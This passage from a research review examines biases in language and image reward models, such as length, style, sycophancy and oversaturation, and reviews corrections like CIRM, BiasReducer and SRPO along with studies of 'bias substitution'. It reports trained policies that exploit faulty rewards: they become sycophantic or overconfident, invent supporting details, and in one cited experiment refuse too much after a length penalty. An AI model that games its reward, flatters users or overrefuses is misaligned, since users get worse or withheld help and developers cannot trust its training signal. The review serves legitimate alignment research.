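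This is probably because agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong produce similar activations. Given one example of each, a linear classifier could tell them apart only 49% to 77% of the time, depending on the reward model. Whether agreement is good depends on whether the user is right, and a single direction for agreement does not encode that.

The other resistant bias is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The researchers measured it by correlating the reward with how much more probable a text was under one language model than under nine others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

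*One Bias After Another* argues that a linear correction cannot remove this preference, because style is entangled with content and has many sources. The evidence for this is weaker than it is for sycophancy. After the researchers removed one direction, a classifier could still separate styles 53% to 62% of the time. For length, which they class as correctable, the range was 51% to 77%.

### Holding neurons at their median

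Shinoda and colleagues intervene earlier in the network with Causal Intervention for Reward Models (CIRM). It targets five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and words repeated from the prompt. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly, positively or negatively, with each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces the activity of those neurons with their median over the 500 examples. The neurons then have the same activity for every answer, so they can't contribute to a difference in score.

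The method alters 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX. Most of the altered neurons are in the early layers, which suggests that reward models detect these features before they process much of the meaning.

CIRM had small effects on RM-Bench. GRM's accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, and its accuracy on easy ones fell by half a point. FsfairX's accuracy on hard comparisons fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The researchers consider the lack of a trade-off an advantage over calibration. But the gap in accuracy between easy and hard comparisons stayed almost as wide as before, so style still affects the score.

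The results for trained policies are somewhat better. The researchers used each reward model to label answers, trained Llama 3 8B on the labels with DPO, and compared the policy with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

| Labels from | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| GRM with calibration | 39.8% | 47.6% | 2,119 |
| GRM with CIRM | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |
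| FsfairX | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX with calibration | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

CIRM raised both win rates without making answers noticeably shorter. With FsfairX, the longer answer won about 63% of the labels with or without CIRM, so a weaker length bias is unlikely to explain that gain.

### Editing the final layer for each dataset

Projection can also work by changing weights. If the final layer multiplies the state by weights $w$, then removing the direction $p$ from every state gives the same scores as replacing $w$ with $w - (w \cdot p)\,p$. BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, makes an edit of this form:

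$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

Here $C_a$ is the direction in which the states vary with an attribute $a$, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The method differs from projection mainly in how it chooses the direction, the strength and the biases to correct.

To find the directions, the researchers train a small separate network on differences between the states of chosen and rejected answers. They assign each attribute one of the network's internal numbers and train that number to track the attribute in both ordinary pairs and deliberate rewrites. For each attribute, they pick the correction strength that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount.

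For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top-ranked edit or a combination of several. This step needs answers and scores but no preference labels. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models, with the better of two fine-tuning methods for comparison.

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuning | One edit | Several edits |
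|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |

Choosing edits for each dataset helped. On Arena-StyleConflict, an edit chosen for that dataset raised accuracy by 15.7 points, compared with 10.1 points for the best single edit according to the original preference data.

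The gains are weak evidence that the models judge content better. Any reduction in the style bonus raises accuracy on the hard RM-Bench comparisons and on Arena-StyleConflict, where a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

As a better test, the researchers trained two small language models against a Mistral 7B reward model, with and without the edits, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate their answers. With the original reward, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 words to 331, but their average rating barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. With the edited reward, its answers averaged 285 words and a rating of 4.53. For Llama 3.2 3B, the edited reward gave shorter answers of the same quality. The original reward also made both models more sycophantic, while the edited reward made them less so.

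### Averaging image reward models

Averaging several image reward models weakens opposing biases but keeps shared ones. If one model adds 0.4 to an image's score for vivid colour and another subtracts 0.2, their average adds 0.1. If they add 0.3 and 0.5 for an attractive face, the average still adds 0.4.

Yuan and colleagues repeated their inpainting experiment, replacing the single model's score with each picture's average rank across nine scorers. They averaged ranks rather than scores because reward models use different scales. GPT-4 then gave BrushNet's pictures a colour rating of 78.5, compared with 70.6 after training on PickScore and 81.3 after training on HPSv2.

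When trained on the average of the reward models, BrushNet scored 82.2 for overall quality and FLUX.1 Fill scored 84.6. Each was within 0.6 points of its score with the better single reward model, so a developer who doesn't know which reward model suits a generator can average them and lose little quality.

Biases that the reward models share remain a problem, and Yuan and colleagues found that refining the training objective amplified them. They compensated by giving more weight to CLIP and another image–text network, neither of which had learned from preference data. Shen and colleagues object more generally that averaging only adjusts the strength of each reward, so the result is a compromise between biases.

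### A separate reward for malformed objects

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to catch faults such as duplicated limbs. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, with a yes-or-no question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers left the model unchanged and used about 200 labelled images to rewrite the question automatically until the answers separated flawed pictures from sound ones.

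In a test on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound and one flawed picture, ArtifactReward had an accuracy of 0.80, counting ties as half. Eight existing rewards scored between 0.39 and 0.68, with ImageReward the highest. HPS was close to chance at 0.53, and the LAION aesthetics predictor rated the flawed picture higher more often than not. ArtifactReward should have an advantage on this test, since the researchers designed it to distinguish sound pictures from flawed ones.

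Adding ArtifactReward to HPS when training Janus-Pro-1B raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Adding it to each of the other rewards tested also raised realism. The aesthetic score fell only when HPS was part of the reward, perhaps because ArtifactReward diluted HPS's preference for striking pictures. ArtifactReward doesn't target colour, so it complements a correction for oversaturation but can't replace one.

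### Scoring one picture under contrasting descriptions

Shen and colleagues cancel a bias by using the same reward model twice. Their method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), adds a phrase for a desired look to the prompt, such as one asking for realism, and scores the picture. It then scores the same picture with a phrase for an unwanted look and subtracts the second score from the first. For reward models based on CLIP, which compare a vector $f(y)$ for the picture with a vector for the text, the result is

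$$r_{\text{SRPO}}(y) = f(y) \cdot (C_1 - C_2)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the text vectors with the desired and unwanted phrases. If a reward model adds 0.5 to any reddish picture whatever the text, the 0.5 appears in both scores and disappears from the difference. A bonus that depends on the phrase does not cancel. Credit for matching the rest of the prompt may partly cancel too, because both texts contain it.

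The researchers used HPSv2.1 to train FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. Ten trained annotators and three experts evaluated pictures for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The table shows the percentage of pictures rated "excellent".

| Training | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Same training method, ordinary HPSv2.1 score | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
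| SRPO | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

Training on the ordinary score made the pictures slightly worse, so the improvement came from the contrast between descriptions. SRPO left the average HPSv2.1 score unchanged at 0.289, while ordinary training raised it to 0.294. The large improvement that people saw therefore did not raise the original reward score.

The contrast cancels a bias, but it also makes realism a new goal. Annotators rated realism among other qualities, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from each effect. The method also depends on the reward model recognizing the added phrase. It worked well for "painting", the most frequent style word in HPSv2's training data, but less well for "cyberpunk", which is rarer there and produced grid-like artefacts.

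## When removing one bias overshoots or moves the pressure to another

Researchers often judge a correction by how much it weakens the link between the score and the targeted feature. That check doesn't show how a policy will change when it trains on the corrected score. The correction may go too far and make the outputs worse, or the policy may start raising its score through another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this second problem bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They argue that the usual tests can't detect it and report an experiment in which a length penalty made a policy overconfident and less accurate.

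### How removing a length bonus can raise confidence

Substitution can happen because features are often correlated. Suppose that in a policy's answers, length correlates at −0.5 with confident tone, because hedges add words, and at 0.3 with accuracy, because some long answers work through the problem. Tone and accuracy are uncorrelated. The reward is the sum of the three features, each measured in standard deviations and multiplied by 0.4.

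In the normal model used earlier for optimization, training shifts a feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by the strength of the KL penalty $\beta$. For confidence, this gives

$$\text{shift in confidence} = \frac{w_c + \rho\, w_\ell}{\beta}$$

where $w_c$ and $w_\ell$ are the weights on confidence and length, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. The table shows the shifts with $\beta = 1$ for three different weights on length.

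| Weight on length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | Shift in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (original bonus) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0 (bonus removed) | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −0.4 (bonus turned into a penalty) | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Removing the length bonus doubles the shift in confidence, even though the weight on confidence stays the same. The bonus favoured long answers, which contain more hedges, so it partly offset the reward for confidence. It also favoured answers that work through the problem, so accuracy improves less without it.

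Real answers have correlated features too. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster in the sample to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour sycophantic replies. But when the models had to give a separate one-word verdict, verdicts in the poster's favour were not reliably associated with reply length, so the result depends on how one measures sycophancy.

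### Training with a length penalty

For their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO and a KL penalty. The reward was the score from Skywork Llama 8B, one of the newer reward models in the arithmetic test, minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens in the answer. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting for 600 steps.

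They then gave each policy 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and asked it to state an answer and the probability that the answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answers with the reference answers. To check general ability, they also gave the policies 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of answers (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
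| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers that became wrong after the user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the strongest penalty, answers became 17% shorter than without one. The policies also stated slightly more confidence, gave many more wrong answers on TriviaQA, and became worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The penalty caused these changes, not reinforcement learning in general, because confidence and accuracy stayed at about their starting levels without it. MMLU accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a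 success. Sycophancy didn't change significantly either, although it was associated with shorter replies in the Reddit data.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret these results as pressure moving from length to confidence, which fits the evidence that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. But confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growing gap comes from the loss of accuracy. The penalty may instead have made the policy worse at answering open questions without lowering its confidence to match. The researchers did not test whether the policies had come to earn more of their reward from stated confidence, a test that would help distinguish these explanations.

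They also did not count refusals, which would lower accuracy on TriviaQA. They consider refusals an unlikely cause, but cite an experiment by Yuchun Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a length penalty became overcautious and refused too much. Excessive refusal would be a different substitution from the one in the Llama experiment.

The size of the penalty matters too. With $\lambda = 4$, answers were about as long as before training, so the penalty roughly cancelled the growth from the reward. Accuracy and confidence changed for the worse, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The harm was clear with $\lambda = 8$, which made answers shorter than before training. At that setting, an answer 50 tokens longer than another loses 4 points, which turns an even comparison into a 98% chance of losing under the Bradley–Terry model. The experiment is therefore better evidence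 about strong length penalties than about corrections that remove only a measured bias.

The exact loss of accuracy is also uncertain. For $\lambda = 8$, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and it cut off answers at 256 tokens during training. Larger policies might find shorter ways to express doubt or exploit a faulty reward more effectively.

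### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies with the same starting policy and KL penalty, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether the outputs really improved and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it gives no further information about an output's quality once we know the output's other features.

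| Real quality of the outputs | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, the benefit of removing one bias outweighs the harm from another. A developer may accept that result but should know about the other bias, because it could grow with further training.

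The definition counts any change in another irrelevant feature, even a desirable one. A length correction that also reduced flattery and improved the answers would therefore count as a contaminated success, even though both biases had weakened. Researchers reporting a correction should state whether each feature moved towards or away from what careful judges want.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature it removes was useful. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only part of the correction to find out which. For example, if a reward model gives long answers a bonus of 1.0 when they deserve 0.6, removing 40% of the bonus would be right and removing all of it would be too much. If no partial correction improves the policy, the feature probably carried information that the reward model could not get elsewhere.

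The outcome can also depend on the audit set, the fixed collection of outputs on which developers measure the bias and fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that first fell and then rose as a feature increased. When the audit set's average for that feature was zero, they estimated a weight of 1.0 and the correction caused a harmful substitution. When the average was −1.5, the estimate was −1.4 and the correction produced a contaminated success. The relationship between length and reward is also curved in reward models, so a straight-line correction fitted to short answers could be wrong for long ones.

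### What audit scores cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from an audit set alone can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every output in the set. Better labels and more test features therefore don't solve the problem if the test uses only those fixed outputs.

The proof constructs four cases that share the same reward model, correction, audit set and true measure of quality, and differ only in the starting policy. The table adapts the proof to length and confidence, and reverses the sign of one correlation so that confidence rises instead of falling. The reward gives length, confidence and accuracy a weight of 1 each, but only accuracy counts toward true quality. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit set, $\beta = 1$, and the correction removes the length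 bonus.

| Correlation of length and confidence in the policy's answers | Correlation of length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases have identical audit scores because they share the same audit set and both rewards. The outcomes differ because removing the length bonus also changes whatever correlates with length in a particular policy's answers. One policy's answers may be longer when they are carefully reasoned, and another's when they are confused. An audit set made from other models' answers doesn't contain that information.

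Audit scores can still be useful, even though the theorem shows that they can fail. In a study that Lamparth and colleagues discuss, Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimized a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy performance under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under PPO. A developer can reasonably use a benchmark to discard poor reward models, but not to certify that a correction worked.

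The proof also assumes that the audit set differs from the starting policy's outputs. If the audit set is a large sample of those outputs, a developer who knows $\beta$ can weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what training would produce. The estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the policy towards outputs it rarely produced at the start, which is also when reward hacking is most likely.

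Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. If a correction halves the difference between every pair of scores, the same output still scores higher in each pair, so accuracy doesn't change, but training proceeds as if $\beta$ had doubled. The policy then moves less, and its biases may shrink simply because training is weaker. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a correction.

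### Which measurements are enough

A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by also examining outputs from the two trained policies. The developer needs to measure the change in real quality and in every irrelevant feature that the correction did not target. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements determine the class, but the measurements are difficult to obtain.

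One requirement for telling harmful substitution from neutral substitution is a trustworthy measure of quality. The Llama experiment used TriviaQA accuracy and found harmful substitution. Measured by MMLU, the same policies would have shown no loss of quality, and the result would have been neutral substitution. Using another reward model as the measure is risky because it may share the bias.

The developer also needs a complete list of irrelevant features. A test that tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can't detect a policy that has started to invent supporting details. This could happen, because an audit by Zifan Wang and colleagues found that the Skywork model used in the experiment rewards such details, but a strong language model acting as a judge does not. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a developer can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.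 Their method also compares only averages, so it would miss a policy that became too confident on hard questions and too hesitant on easy ones.

They recommend running best-of-N or a short period of training with the corrected reward, using at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Best-of-N takes much less compute than training, but it is a weaker test because it can only select from outputs the original policy already produces.

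### Testing published corrections again

Lamparth and colleagues applied this approach to two existing length corrections. The calibration method of Huang and colleagues subtracts the score predicted from an answer's length, and the projection method of *One Bias After Another* removes a length direction from the activations. Five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt, before and after correction.

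Calibration almost eliminated the average correlation between score and length across all AlpacaEval answers, but not among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-N compares. The table shows the correlation within prompts for each model. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the answers selected with each correction to those selected without it, after adjusting for length.

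| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before and after calibration | GSM8K, before and after calibration | Win rate with calibration | Win rate with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.02 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | −0.01 → 0.13 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
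| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 48.7% | 46.2% |

After calibration, the four newer models all preferred shorter answers to the same prompt on AlpacaEval. AllenAI's model already had a slight preference for them, which calibration strengthened. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five models favouring longer solutions.

The two results probably have the same cause. Calibration removes the trend between length and score across all prompts, which may differ from the trend within each prompt. Hard arithmetic problems tend to need longer solutions and may get lower scores, so scores can fall with length across all prompts. Subtracting that trend gives long solutions a bonus, even if the reward model scored long and short solutions to the same problem equally.

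The effects on answer quality were mostly small. With calibration, win rates ranged from 1.8 points below even to 1.2 points above. The largest loss on GSM8K was for AllenAI's model, whose selected solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9% correct. Projection did better for four of the models but worse for AllenAI's, where it had the lowest win rate in the table. Lamparth and colleagues, three of whom helped develop projection, count that result as a failure. They can't say whether the failures were overcorrections or substitutions because they didn't measure other features of the selected answers.

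The overall correlation between score and length, the usual measure of length bias, can also make a useful correction look harmful. In *One Bias After Another*, projection raised this correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 for one recent reward model. The model's developers had trained it to avoid favouring long answers, which led it to penalise them, and projection partly reversed that penalty. A developer who wanted a correlation near zero would have rejected this change.

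### A survey of thirty works

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models and preference training. Five show quality falling in at least one setting, including the two whose corrections they had retested. Twelve report better policies but give too little information about changes in other features, and the other thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. None reports enough to confirm that its correction succeeded, and none measured how confident the trained policy had become.

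Balancing training data by length can improve results on one dataset and worsen them on another. Singhal and colleagues trained policies on reward models whose data had the longer answer winning as often as the shorter one. Simulated annotators preferred these policies' answers to those from ordinary training 57% of the time on Stack but 44% of the time on RLCD.

A method without certification may still have worked, since most of these works came out before anyone had proposed the standard. For example, the corrected reward of Kim and colleagues nearly doubled a policy's length-controlled win rate, which makes a real improvement likely, although the policy could still have gained an unmeasured bias. The length-controlled win rate also still depends partly on length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which changing only the requested length of a model's answers moved this rate between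 23% and 29%.

### When users want a long answer

Bu and colleagues tested length corrections that ignore the prompt. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the tests showed that both balanced training data and ODIN, which uses separate heads for length and quality, weakened the link between score and length but made the reward model less accurate. On prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer, the corrections more than doubled the reward model's error rate.

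Bu and colleagues proposed an adaptive method that keeps the separate length score and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. A long answer could then get a larger bonus for its length when the prompt asks for a detailed travel plan than when it asks for the name of a capital city. They trained policies with PPO on each reward and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those from a policy trained on the ordinary reward.

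| Reward used in training | Wins against ordinary reward | Losses | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 261 |
| Balanced data | 25% | 45% | 125 |
| ODIN | 28% | 31% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 37% | 28% | 228 |

Training on the balanced reward made answers much shorter than the starting policy's, which averaged 198 tokens. As in the Llama experiment, quality fell when the correction pushed length below its original level. The adaptive reward let answers grow somewhat longer and produced the best ones.

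These results support adapting the correction to each prompt, but they come from single training runs without error estimates. The ODIN paper had reported better results when comparing policies at the same answer length, whereas Bu and colleagues compared them after the same number of training steps. An adaptive weight can also relearn the annotators' bias, because the reward model still has to infer from their choices when a long answer is useful.

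### Substitution in images

Lamparth and colleagues tested only language models, but similar problems occur in image classifiers. Zhiheng Li and colleagues found in 2023 that training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue could make it rely more on another. Their finding doesn't show that an image generator would exploit the second cue, because classifiers don't produce pictures.

The definitions of saturation and brightness suggest how an image generator could replace one bias with another. Suppose a reward favours bright pictures and a developer subtracts a penalty for saturation. A reddish pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 100 has a saturation of 0.50 and a brightness of 130. Adding 50 to each value lowers its saturation to 0.40 and raises its brightness to 180. Making the picture paler could therefore both reduce the penalty and increase the reward for brightness.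 Measured saturation would improve while the picture became overexposed.

Researchers could test this by training a generator on ImageReward with and without a saturation penalty, then measuring brightness, contrast and whiteness automatically and asking people to judge the pictures. ImageReward suits this test because Beltran-Velez and colleagues found that stronger training on it makes pictures brighter and whiter. The correction for attractive faces needs a similar test. Mannering and colleagues showed that it weakens the correlation between attractiveness and the score across finished pictures, but a generator trained on the adjusted score might still tend to produce young faces or smooth skin.
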